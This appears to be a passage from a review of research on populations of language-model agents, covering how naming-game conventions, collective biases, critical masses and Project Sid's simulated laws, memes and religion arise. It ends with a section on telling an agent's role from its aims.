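In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated large populations by extracting the model's choices in advance, as Passaro and colleagues did. (Ariel Flint is the Ariel Flint Ashery of the earlier experiments.) They studied the same game with two words and a memory of five interactions.

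Each interaction an agent remembers has four possible outcomes, depending on what it played and what it met. With up to five interactions in memory, the number of possible memory states is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365. For each state, Flint and colleagues followed the same steps:

1. They wrote the prompt that an agent in that state would receive.
2. They had the model compute a score for every piece of text that could come next, at the position where the answer belongs.
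3. They kept only the scores of the two allowed words, w₁ and w₂, and converted them into probabilities.

The probability of the first word is

P₁ = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T)),

where T is the temperature, which they set at 0.5. The 1,365 probabilities make up the agent's policy. In a simulation, an agent looks up the probability for its current memory and draws a word, with no further call to the model.

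In a preprint with the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested this shortcut on Microsoft's Phi-4 by comparing the extracted probabilities for 64 memory states with 1,000 ordinary answers in each state. Four states differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. They also ran populations with both methods for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results agreed closely at every population size they compared.

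The shortcut's success affects how to interpret collective bias. Flint and colleagues argue that this bias is not a simple reflection of individual tendencies, and they are right that no single measure of an agent's initial preference predicts it. But their simulations contain only one agent's policy and a rule for pairing agents at random, so anyone who tested a single agent on all 1,365 memories could calculate what the group would do. Interaction supplies the memories, which determine which parts of the policy the agents use.

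### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

Flint and colleagues extracted policies from four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1) for eleven pairs of words. They chose pairs with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", that earlier research had found to be sensitive to bias. Each population had 24 copies of one model, and they ran each combination of model and word pair 1,000 times.

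Interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, reversed others, and produced a preference where single agents had none. When the options were "American" and "Mexican", both Llama and GPT-4o agents initially favoured "Mexican", and their populations settled on it even more often. With "White" and "African", single agents were neutral but populations favoured "African". With "straight" and "gay", single agents favoured "straight" but populations favoured "gay".

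The minimal naming game can reproduce only the first of these effects. In the version that Flint and colleagues used for comparison, an agent with both words on its list picks "straight" with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, neither word has an advantage, and if it is higher, interaction can only help "straight". Creating or reversing a preference requires agents whose leaning changes with their memories, as Llama 3.1's does with Q and M.

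The models differed greatly. For each word pair, Llama populations settled on the same word in nearly every run. GPT-4o populations showed only mild collective bias, while the bias of QwQ populations varied widely. Phi-4 came closest to the minimal naming game but still departed strongly from it for five of the eleven pairs. Single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet QwQ and Phi-4 populations favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his".

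Such differences make it unlikely that the word alone determines the result. If "her" were simply a more natural answer in this game, all four kinds of population should have preferred it.

### Why the number of agents matters

Larger populations settled on the strong word more reliably, for every model and word pair that reached agreement. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10 and 98.1% with 100. With 1,000 agents it won every run, to three significant figures. (The preprint gave 62.6% for the smallest group and the same values for the other three.)

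The population size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, who wrote the university's announcement of the study. Two were enough for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall". For QwQ agents choosing between "Black" and "White", chance still affected the outcome in populations of about 10,000.

A group's size can also change which word it favours. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" at the start, and so did the smallest groups, but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

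This reversal makes sense if agents favour one word at first and a different word later. In a very small group, a word that gets an early lead quickly fills most agents' memories, and the game ends within a few rounds. The winner therefore tends to be the word that agents prefer when their memories are empty. In a larger group, disagreement lasts longer, so agents spend more time with mixed memories, and the preferences they have in those states affect the result more than their initial preferences do.

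At intermediate population sizes, some runs reach agreement almost immediately, while others remain undecided for a long time. In very large populations, nearly every run takes about the same time and ends with the same word.

In an additional test, Flint and colleagues let agents give short reasons for their choices and added these to the agents' memories. Collective bias still appeared without individual bias and still grew with group size. They did not establish whether reversal also occurs when agents can give reasons.

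### The equation for a very large population

To explain why large populations are predictable, Flint and colleagues derived a mean-field equation, which describes a population so large that chance differences between agents average out. Let xₖ be the share of agents in memory state k. It changes according to

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The term −xₖ represents agents leaving state k, because each interaction gives an agent a new memory. The double sum represents agents entering state k. A randomly chosen agent is in state i with probability xᵢ, and its partner is in state j with probability xⱼ. Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that their interaction moves the agent from state i to state k. One unit of time corresponds to one interaction per agent.

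The policy supplies Pₖ(i, j). Suppose an agent in state i plays M with probability qᵢ, and its partner plays M with probability qⱼ. The agent's memory gains one of four entries:

- "played M, met M", with probability qᵢqⱼ
- "played M, met Q", with probability qᵢ(1−qⱼ)
- "played Q, met M", with probability (1−qᵢ)qⱼ
- "played Q, met Q", with probability (1−qᵢ)(1−qⱼ)

If the memory is full, the oldest entry drops out. Each of the 1,365 states has its own equation, and together the equations predict the whole course of a game.

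Once the whole population agrees on either word, nothing changes, as long as agents that remember only one word always play it. Flint and colleagues then calculated whether the population would return to agreement after a small disturbance. Such a disturbance grows or shrinks roughly as e^(λt), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the linearised equations, so agreement is stable if λ is negative and unstable if it is positive.

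The values in the preprint of Flint and colleagues illustrate the main possibilities:

| Model and words | λ at agreement on the first word | λ at agreement on the second word | What a very large population does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "White" and "African" | 0.433 | −0.453 | Only agreement on "African" lasts |
| GPT-4o, "White" and "African" | −0.616 | −0.918 | Either could last, but "African" wins from empty memories |
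| Llama, "less" and "more" | 0.207 | 0.169 | Neither lasts, so both words remain in use |

The bottom row explains why Llama populations failed to agree on "less" or "more" even when every agent could meet every other. Whenever a population nearly agrees on one of the words, the agreement breaks down.

With GPT-4o, both agreements are stable, but only one occurs in large populations. Each stable state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. The game always starts with empty memories and the equation is deterministic, so it always leads to the same word.

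In a real population, chance can push the game into the other basin. If each agent is equally likely to say either word first, the share choosing "African" typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points among 10 agents, 5 points among 100, and half a point among 10,000. A small group is therefore far more likely to cross the border between the basins by chance.

This probably also explains why the threshold varies so much. Llama with "short" and "tall" became predictable at two agents, while QwQ with "Black" and "White" became predictable at around 10,000. Both agreements are stable in each game, so stability alone can't explain the difference. The QwQ game may start much closer to the border.

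### Agreement from sampling noise alone

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, starts from a simpler case, in which agents have no preference at all, even with mixed memories. Chance then has to choose the winner. In Tanaka's model, each agent has a belief, which is a list of probabilities for K possible labels. At each step, a random speaker draws a label from its belief, and a random listener moves its own belief towards that label:

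x_L′ = (1 − α)x_L + αy.

Here x_L is the listener's belief, and y is a list with a 1 for the label it heard and a 0 for the others. The adaptation rate α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the listener responds. If α is 0.5 and an undecided listener hears "Dog" rather than "Cat", its belief in "Dog" rises from 50% to 75%. It is then more likely to say "Dog" the next time it speaks, and the agent that hears it will treat that as new evidence. One arbitrary draw can spread through the group this way. Tanaka calls the process memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a gene becomes common by chance.

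Tanaka measures agreement with U, the sum of the squared probabilities in the population's average belief x̄. It equals the chance that two labels drawn independently from the average belief match, so it is 1/K when all labels are equally popular and 1 when everyone agrees. The effect of sampling on U follows in a few steps:

1. Only the listener changes, so x̄ moves by (α/N)(y − x_L).
2. U therefore changes by (2α/N) x̄·(y − x_L) + (α²/N²)|y − x_L|².
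3. The label y and the listener's belief x_L both equal x̄ on average, because the speaker and listener are random. The first term thus averages to zero.
4. In the second term, y − x_L can be split into y − x_S and x_S − x_L, where x_S is the speaker's belief. The label equals x_S on average, so the squared lengths of the two parts simply add up.
5. The part x_S − x_L comes from differences between agents. The part y − x_S comes from having to say a single label. Its average squared length is 1 − |x_S|², because |y|² is 1 and y·x_S averages |x_S|².

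Sampling therefore raises U by an average of

(α²/N²)(1 − |x_S|²)

per interaction. This is positive unless the speaker is completely certain. If speakers could pass on their whole belief instead of one label, the term would disappear, and a population of identical, undecided agents would stay undecided forever. If a speaker draws m labels and passes on all of them, the term is m times smaller.

If agents' beliefs stay similar, the remaining distance 1 − U shrinks by a fraction α²/(mN) in each population round of N interactions, so the characteristic time is mN/α² rounds. For 24 agents, one label per message and an α of 0.5, this is 24/0.25 = 96 rounds. With two possible labels, U would rise from 0.5 to about 0.82 in that time and pass 0.9 after about 155 rounds.

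In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, populations of 24 mostly agreed by round 15, with ten letters to choose from instead of two. Their game differs in that both agents learn from each meeting and matches earn points. A much higher α would also close most of the gap in speed. Still, the speed suggests those agents didn't rely on drift alone, and their habit of keeping a letter that worked is a likely reason.

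Tanaka tested the model with copies of GPT-4o and of Claude Haiku 4.5, in groups of 2 to 32. The agents chose among three meaningless five-character labels, remembered the last ten labels they had heard and received no reward. But their prompt said that both players were choosing a label for the same thing, which may suggest that they should agree.

Early growth in U fell roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions needed for agreement rose roughly as N², as the model predicts. In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents, early growth was roughly proportional to 1/m.

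The result for agreement times is weaker for the larger groups. Each group size had only five runs of 30 rounds, and Tanaka averaged the times only over runs that ended in agreement. Even with α at its maximum of 1, the formula gives about 61 rounds for 32 agents to reach the required U of 0.9, which is about twice the length of a run. Tanaka notes that drift can be faster than the formula predicts at high α, but the average would still have excluded slow runs.

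### From luck to bias

A slight preference changes the outcome if the group is large enough. Tanaka represents it by a number h that tilts every draw towards one of two labels. For an undecided speaker, an h of 0.02 raises the chance of saying that label from 50% to 50.5%. The probability that the label wins is then approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α.

The adaptation rate α does enter the condition. Preference shifts the average belief at a rate proportional to αh per round, while sampling noise spreads it out at a rate proportional to α²/(mN). Dividing the first by the second gives Γ. Agents that respond more strongly to each message amplify both effects, but they amplify the noise more, so luck matters in larger groups. The change from luck to bias occurs around N = α/(m|h|). With an h of 0.02 and one label per message, the formula gives these chances for the favoured label:

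| Number of agents | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58% | 54% |
| 24 | 72% | 62% |
| 100 | 98% | 88% |
| 800 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Tanaka's runs with GPT-4o show a similar change. The agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat". With 8 agents, the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 agents, "Cat" won consistently. Anyone who saw only one run of the small group could easily mistake luck for a shared preference or a reasoned decision.

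Flint and colleagues call an agent neutral if its first choice is within a small statistical distance of an even split, which allows a preference of up to roughly 50.7%. But under the formula, a preference of only 50.5% would decide nearly all games among 100 agents at an α of 0.5 if it affected every draw. In large populations, some preferences that seem to come from interaction may therefore be small individual preferences that interaction has amplified.

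Tanaka's model doesn't fit all of the results. It predicts that the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the number of agents. In the GPT-4o games of Flint and colleagues, the odds in favour of "African" were about 2.6 to 1 with 10 agents. The model therefore predicts odds of more than 12,000 to 1 with 100 agents, but they were about 52 to 1. This may be because agents with memories tend to lock in an early lead, so luck still has some influence in larger groups.

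The model can't produce a reversal either, because h always favours the same label and a larger group can only make that label more likely to win. Llama's switch from "straight" to "gay" requires a preference that depends on memory, and the extracted policies contain such a preference.

### What the chosen words say about values

The prompt presents "gay" and "straight" as two actions in a game and gives them no context. Agents try to use the same word as others only to earn points, and matching on either word earns the same number. A population that settles on "gay" rather than "straight" therefore hasn't expressed a view about sexuality.

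Flint and colleagues call the gap between individual and collective preferences "collective misalignment", but state that it does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values. They suggest that individual preferences may come from patterns in the training text, from later training or from the wording of the prompt, and that their experiment can't separate these sources.

Experiments with meaningless labels are further evidence that a group's preference for a word need not reflect the model's values. In the experiments of Ashery and colleagues, Llama 3 populations also favoured one of two random six-character strings that single agents had chosen equally often. A model can hardly have a moral attitude towards such a string. The social meaning of "gay" or "African" may still have influenced which word a group favoured, but the collective bias alone doesn't show that it did.

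Agents in a large group may hold an opinion mainly because the others do, in which case the opinion reveals little about the model's own leanings. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models on pairs of opposing opinions in groups of 20 to 500. It describes the agents' choices with two numbers, one for the pull of the majority and one for the agents' own bias towards one of the opinions. In larger groups, the pull of the majority stayed level or rose slightly, while the bias tended to weaken.

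The word experiments show that testing one copy with an empty memory is not enough to predict what many copies will do. This could matter when the options affect people. For example, if copies of a model had to agree on one of two equally qualified job candidates, a preference that appeared only after some disagreement could favour the same kind of candidate every time, and tests of first choices would not detect it.

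An experimenter could test whether agents value a word for its own sake by making a match on it earn fewer points than a match on another word. For example, a match on M could earn 100 points and a match on Q 110. Agents that wanted only points should then prefer Q, and any that kept choosing M would be giving up points for it. The agents would have to start with empty memories. In a group that already used M, a lone agent that switched to Q would lose 50 points instead of gaining 100, so it would have good reason to stay with M even if it did not value M itself.

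## How shared rules and beliefs last, spread and get overturned

Once a naming-game population has agreed on M, any single agent that tries Q loses points. Ashery and colleagues tested whether such agreement lasts by starting populations in full agreement on one letter and letting them play on. With three of their four models, the populations kept their starting letter in every run, whichever of the two it was.

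A group of agents can still overturn a convention by always using a different option, whatever they experience. Such a group is called a committed minority, and the critical mass is the smallest committed minority that overturns the convention.

### How a minority can outweigh a majority

Suppose an agent's partner plays Q with probability q. Playing Q then earns 100q − 50(1−q) points on average, and playing M earns 100(1−q) − 50q. Q earns more only if q is above one half. An agent that knew the exact share of Q players would therefore keep playing M until half the population had switched to Q.

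Agents in these games see only their last few partners, though, so they can misjudge which convention is more common. Suppose a large population starts out playing M, and each uncommitted agent plays whatever most of its last five partners played. If 25% of the population is committed to Q, about 10% of the uncommitted agents will have met Q at least three times in five. They switch to Q, which raises its share of the whole population to 33%. The remaining agents now meet Q more often, so more of them switch. After each agent has met five new partners, Q's share reaches 40%, and further rounds of five raise it to 49%, 61%, 78% and 94%.

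When only 10% of the agents are committed, the same process stops almost at once. Fewer than 1% of the uncommitted agents meet Q three times in five encounters, and Q's share levels off at 11%.

The critical mass lies between these cases. Let p be the committed share and x the share of the whole population playing Q. The population is in balance when

x = p + (1 − p) f(x),

where f(x) is the probability that most of an agent's remembered partners played Q. For a memory of five, f(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵. When p is small, the equation has a solution at which most agents still play M. That solution disappears when p passes about 16.5%, and the population then moves all the way to Q. The same calculation gives a critical mass of 11% for a memory of three and 24% for a memory of twelve (if agents break ties at random). Longer memories protect a convention because a run of unusual partners is less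 likely to fill half of them.

Unlike real agents, these agents have no preference between the letters and follow the majority exactly, so the figures are mainly useful as a baseline.

### The 25% found in human groups

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured critical mass in people. They placed 194 participants in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs played a face-naming game like the one in Centola and Baronchelli's earlier experiment. Once a group settled on a name, a fixed number of confederates began pushing a different one.

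The groups formed five pairs. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other. In the groups below 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. In all five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most participants adopted it. In one pair, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

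The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold for these groups lies between the two. In Centola and colleagues' model, people choose the name with the best expected payoff given their recent interactions. With a memory of twelve interactions, which fits the participants' behaviour well, the model's threshold approaches 24.3% in large populations, almost the same as the baseline above. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal value. For example, people outside the laboratory may be attached to their conventions for reasons other than money.

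### Critical masses from 2% to 67%

In their test with language models, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter, then introduced committed agents that always played the other letter. They counted a flip only if 95% of the last 3N interactions succeeded, where N is the number of agents. For three of the models, the flip also had to happen within 30 population rounds, or about 60 interactions per agent.

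Ashery and colleagues also tracked how often agents played the new letter, which shows that the populations did switch. That success rate alone wouldn't prove it, because in a population of 48 with one committed agent, about 96% of interactions would succeed even if the other 47 kept matching on the old letter.

| Model | Agents | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
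|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The strong convention, M, was harder to overturn than the weak one in every model except Claude, where the thresholds were equal. This makes sense because Claude showed the weakest evidence of collective bias.

Llama 3.1 populations that started in full agreement on Q switched to M immediately, even without committed agents. Full agreement is evidently not enough to maintain a convention if agents occasionally try the alternative and others copy them. Populations that started in agreement on M stayed there under the same conditions, with only minor fluctuations.

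The 2% for Llama 3 is a single agent. The Llama 3 population had twice as many agents as the others, and each agent had a memory of three interactions instead of five. Shorter memories make conventions easier to overturn, so the design may explain part of the difference between Llama 3 and the other models. Each Llama 3 result also comes from only three runs, compared with ten for the others.

At the other extreme, Llama 2 needed a committed majority of 67% to switch the population from M to Q. With one fewer committed agent, 15 in total, an uncommitted agent would meet a committed one about 65% of the time. If the other uncommitted agents all kept playing M, that agent would earn an average of about 2 points per interaction by playing M and about 48 by switching to Q. The population still didn't settle on Q within the time limit. Llama 2 did worst on questions that checked whether the models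 understood the prompt, particularly on counting how often a player had made a choice. Its agents may have misread the evidence in their memories, or they may have favoured M despite the lower score.

Claude's 21% and the human 25% were measured against different standards of success, although they differ by only one agent in a group of 24. The human groups succeeded if more than half of the ordinary participants adopted the new name. The lowest conversion rate among the successful groups was 72%. If 25% of a group is committed and 72% of the others convert, 79% of the group uses the new name, and random pairs match only about two thirds of the time. Ashery and colleagues required 95%, so some of the human successes would have counted as failures by their standard.

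### Who meets whom

The populations above were fully mixed, so it made no difference which agents were committed. In a network, some agents have many more neighbours than others. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on several kinds of network, using the tables of choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues extracted from four models. They defined the critical mass as the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

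On a network with a few very well-connected agents, or hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the positions with the fewest links. The order was the same in every condition, apart from ties.

Most of this difference probably comes from how often other agents meet the committed ones. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had about 55 links each, while the average agent had fewer than 9. These hubs therefore held about 16% of all link ends, the same share that randomly placed agents needed. The least-connected 35% of agents, with four or five links each, held between 16% and 18%. In all three cases, about one in six of an uncommitted agent's neighbours was committed. This is a rough check, since the medians combine different models and pairs of words, but it suggests a convention's stability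 depends less on the number of dissenters than on their share of everyone else's interactions.

When dissenters were placed at random, a sparse network often made conventions easier to overturn. The table compares the median critical mass in a fully mixed population with that in a network where each agent has four neighbours.

| Model | Strong convention, fully mixed | Strong convention, four neighbours | Weak convention, fully mixed | Weak convention, four neighbours |
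|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A likely reason is that random placement gives some agents two or three committed dissenters among their four neighbours. These agents keep meeting the same dissenters, switch permanently and then influence their remaining neighbours, whereas in a fully mixed population they would soon meet others who follow the convention. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's strong conventions were harder to overturn on the sparse network, and the type of network had no consistent effect on QwQ's strong conventions.

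Networks also changed which convention formed, but only in 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. Both were with GPT-4o, for the pairs "she"/"he" and "tall"/"short". Fully mixed populations of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she". When each agent had only four neighbours, 95% of runs settled on "he", and with 100,000 agents all of them did.

In the simulations, the spontaneous switching seen with Llama 3.1 also occurred with other words. Populations that started in agreement on "her" or "short" abandoned the word without any committed agents. By contrast, in seven conditions the convention was overturned only when every agent was committed, so persuasion never overturned it. In all seven, the committed agents took the least-connected positions first.

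Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that the critical mass needed to overturn a convention also depends on the alternative challenging it. A convention that withstands a direct challenge from one rival may still give way to another, and the population may then move from that second convention to the first rival. However, fewer than one in ten indirect routes with a single intermediate convention needed a smaller total commitment than the direct change. A high critical mass against one alternative therefore does not show that a convention is secure.

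### A written law in Project Sid

Agents in a naming game cannot state a rule, but some of the Minecraft agents in *Project Sid* could propose laws, vote on them and discuss religion. These experiments are closer to social life than matching letters is, but Altera, the company that ran them, also supplied much more of the content.

| Experiment | What Altera supplied | What it left to the agents |
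|---|---|---|
| Taxes | A constitution with a 20% tax, signals to pay, a voting procedure, three influencers with fixed views, and occupations for the voters | Whether to pay, what to tell one another, how to vote |
| Topics of interest | Varied personalities, and the names and locations of six towns | Which topics to take up, and where to go |
| Religion | An existing parody religion and 20 priests determined to spread it | Whether to repeat the priests' words or pass them on |

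In the tax experiment, 25 voters lived alongside three influencers who either favoured or opposed taxation. A separate agent managed elections. Each run lasted 20 minutes. Every two minutes, the voters received a signal and had 20 seconds to put part of their inventory into a community chest. Halfway through, they received a revised constitution, which Altera's software had produced in these steps:

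1. The voters and influencers commented on the current constitution.
2. The election manager turned the comments into proposed amendments.
3. The 25 voters chose yes, no or abstain for each amendment.
4. The election manager counted the votes and rewrote the constitution.

Before the constitution changed, the voters paid about 20% in tax on average, as it required. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the new constitution lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. Across four runs with each kind of influencer, payments rose after the change when the influencers favoured taxes and fell when they opposed them.

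When Altera froze the constitution, payments stayed the same. The agents still heard the influencers and gave their opinions, but their opinions could no longer change the law. This control shows that the influencers affected payments by getting the law changed rather than by persuading voters to ignore it.

The new tax rate came from the prompts, not from the agents. The example prompt for an anti-tax influencer included the claim that the rate "should be around 5-10%", exactly the range the voters adopted in that run. The example for the pro-tax side called for at least 25%. Altera also encouraged change in general by asking agents "What should change?" and telling the election manager to create "a few amendments" from the answers. Because those answers included the influencers' own comments, an influencer could get its view into a proposal without persuading anyone. Voters still had to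 approve the proposal, and *Project Sid* reports that their comments and votes shifted towards the influencers' position.

Three of the 28 participants, about 11%, were influencers. This share isn't a critical mass, because the influencers had no existing majority among the voters to overturn. Altera also never varied the number of influencers, so one might have been enough.

The second control used a much simpler agent, with little more than a memory, a set of Minecraft skills and the Cognitive Controller, PIANO's central decision-maker. These agents paid more tax after the constitutional change whether the influencers supported or opposed taxes. *Project Sid* concludes that the missing modules are necessary for influence to spread. That seems reasonable, but Altera removed the social, goal and grounding modules together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't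 show where the influence failed. The simpler agents may have ignored the influencers when they voted, or passed a tax cut and then failed to follow it.

Altera chose not to include police, although a guard among the agents often decided to stand by the chests. The lack of police makes the voters' compliance interesting, but the tax experiment doesn't establish that paying was a convention, because a voter's compliance may not depend on what other voters do. An agent that reads a law in its prompt and receives a signal to pay might hand over 20% even if it were alone in the village. By contrast, an agent in a naming game has no reason to play M unless others play it too.

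Placing a voter among agents that never pay would test this. If it kept paying, it would be following the text. If it stopped, compliance would depend at least partly on its neighbours, and a committed minority of tax evaders might bring down the whole system. As a further control, researchers could change the tax rate halfway through without a vote. If payments followed the new rate just as closely, voting would explain how the law changed but not why the agents obeyed it.

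### Topics that differed between towns

Altera studied how ideas spread in a single two-and-a-half-hour run with 500 agents. About 200 started in six towns and the rest in the countryside, and all were free to travel. A language model generated names and personalities for all the agents except the priests. One example is a laid-back villager who avoids work.

*Project Sid* calls the agents' recurring topics memes. A language model summarised the agents' activities and listed themes with keywords such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation". Altera then counted the keywords over time. Ecological topics were popular in the town of Woodhaven, and pranks were popular in Clearwater. Topics rose and fell at different times in different towns. Agents in the countryside produced far fewer memes, even after adjusting for population.

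It is unclear whether Altera counted topics in the agents' conversations, as described in the results, or keywords in the history of their goals, as described in the methods section. An agent may intend to plant trees without telling anyone, or talk about dancing without ever doing it. The difference matters for any claim that ideas spread, because only what an agent says can reach its neighbours directly.

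The towns could also have come to differ without much influence between agents. Each began with only 33 randomly placed residents, so one may have received several pranksters by chance. The towns' names and surroundings, which were in every agent's memory, may also have played a part. Woodhaven was in a forest, so a model asked to plan a day there could easily include ecology in the plan without any influence from other agents, though Clearwater has no equally obvious connection to pranks.

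Repeating the run with the same personalities assigned to different towns would help separate these explanations. If pranks moved with the pranksters, personality would be the main cause. If ecology stayed in Woodhaven whoever lived there, the main cause would be the town's name or location. If topics appeared in different towns each time, even with the same residents in the same places, that would point to chance events amplified by conversation, much as early matches are amplified in the naming game.

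Agents in towns produced more memes than agents in the countryside, and *Project Sid* infers from this that memes need a minimum density of population and social contact to spread. The comparison doesn't establish a minimum, which would require testing several densities. Isolated agents may also have had fewer occasions to mention social events such as dances and talent shows.

### Twenty priests and a keyword

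Altera deliberately introduced Pastafarianism (the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster), a real-world parody religion that was already in the language model's training data. Prompts described twenty agents in the town of Meadowbrook as passionate believers who couldn't help inviting others to join and had a talent for presenting the faith in terms of other people's interests.

Any other agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a direct convert. One that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect convert. Both groups grew steadily and were still growing after two hours. The area within earshot of priests and converts also grew as they travelled to other towns.

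This method counts an agent as a convert if it says "I will never be a Pastafarian", politely repeats a priest's words, or suggests spaghetti for dinner. Agents can also move up from unconverted to indirect to direct convert, but never down, so an agent that mentions the religion once and then forgets about it remains a convert for the rest of the run.

A count of converts that can't fall will tend to rise even if interest stays flat. Suppose each of the 480 other agents had a 0.5% chance of using one of the words each minute, with no influence from earlier conversations. After two hours, about 217 of them would count as converts, although only two or three would be using the words in a typical minute. Steady growth in the count is weak evidence that belief was spreading. The number of agents using the words in each ten-minute period would be more informative, because it could fall.

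Some evidence suggests that the religion affected more than the agents' vocabulary. *Project Sid* reports that some agents used the direct keywords frequently after first mentioning them. The summary of the agents' goals also lists the Church and pasta-themed gatherings as separate themes, so at least some agents were planning around them. But this summary covered all 500 agents, including the 20 priests, and it describes the religion as something agents used humorously to build community. Agents may therefore have taken part without believing in the Spaghetti Monster, as many human Pastafarians do.

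Altera also mapped which agents had heard a keyword from whom before first using one themselves. The map makes it plausible that the words passed from agent to agent, since villagers don't often say "Pastafarian" unprompted, though "pasta" is much less distinctive. A run without priests would show how many indirect converts appear anyway.

Saying a word shows at most that the word was in an agent's prompt or that the model thought of it. For a language-model agent, belief would have to mean something more lasting, such as a tendency to rely on a claim when making decisions in different situations. Altera could have looked for this by interviewing agents when no priest was nearby, or by removing the priests halfway through the run and checking which agents kept spreading the faith. It could also have required agents to give something up to take part. Many agents started with diamonds, and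 giving them up for the Church after the priests had left would be much stronger evidence of belief than saying "spaghetti".

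## How to tell a different role from a different aim

A farmer and a guard in the same simulated village may both aim to help the village. Or the farmer may have come to value farming itself, whether or not anyone needs the food. On an ordinary day both kinds of farmer plant the same seeds, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to create a situation in which they would act differently.

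### Aim, subgoal, role and habit

An agent pursues an aim for its own sake and a subgoal because it serves an aim. For a program, "for its own sake" can only describe a pattern of choices. An agent with farming as an aim keeps farming when this no longer leads to anything else, gives up other things for it, and looks for new land if it loses its field. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, take a similar approach to the goals of trading agents. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating a complex system as a rational agent with goals can yield useful predictions, and they make no claims about what happens inside the model.

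An agent should drop a subgoal once it learns that the subgoal no longer serves its aim. An agent's role doesn't determine why it does the work. Habits are harder to classify. The trained habit of choosing the letter "A" only decided between equally good options, but a habit can continue after one option becomes better, and then it resembles an aim.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent on a grid where it needed an intermediate step, such as fetching a key for a door, to reach its target. The agent handled such subgoals reliably. In a version without a door, the key was useless, but objects like it still influenced the agent's behaviour. The agent may have valued keys, but it seems more likely that the model associated them with progress. Blocking the direct path to the key would help to distinguish these explanations,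 because an agent that valued keys should look for another route to it.

### One payoff and many jobs

Economists use the term "team" for agents that share an aim and do different work. Marschak introduced the team in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) as a particularly simple form of organization. Radner (2018) defines it as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs, but who control different decisions and may have different information. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Marschak and Radner studied how such a group should gather information and distribute it among its members.

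Every member of a team wants to maximize the same payoff, W(a₁, …, aₙ, s), where aᵢ is what member i does and s is the state of the world. In a group without a common aim, each member has its own payoff, uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ, s). The actions may look the same in both groups. A team usually needs its members to do different things, so a division of labour is not evidence that their aims differ.

Good teamwork is no proof of a common aim either. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considers the head of an organization whose employees care only about their pay. Suppose each employee receives a fixed salary plus a share of what the organization earns:

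uᵢ = Aᵢ + αᵢW, with αᵢ > 0.

Anything that raises W now raises everyone's pay, so purely self-interested employees have reason to act as if they were a team. An experimenter who rewards each agent with a share of the group's score can therefore produce team behaviour without learning anything about the agents' aims.

### Ten villagers and a threat

In a hypothetical village of ten agents, each farmer's harvest needs its own guard to count. With f farmers and g guards, the village's value is min(f, g), the smaller of the two numbers. The best split is five of each, for a value of 5. If raiders then appear and each harvest needs four guards, the value becomes min(f, g/4).

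| Farmers | Guards | Value before the threat | Value under the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the villagers care only about the village and know about the raiders, three farmers should become guards, each adding 0.25 to the village's value. Farmers that value farming itself should resist switching, and if all five keep farming, the village's value remains at 1.25.

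The more farmers value farming, the more firmly they resist moving. Let b be the value of farming to a farmer, in the same units as the village's output. The farmer moves only if the village gains more than b. A farmer with b = 0.5 stays, but one with b = 0.1 moves, and the experimenter can't tell it from a farmer that cares only about the village. Varying the stakes would show more than a single threat could. If a farmer refuses to move for a gain of 0.25 but agrees for a gain of 1, its b is between 0.25 and 1.

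### Why a farmer might stay put

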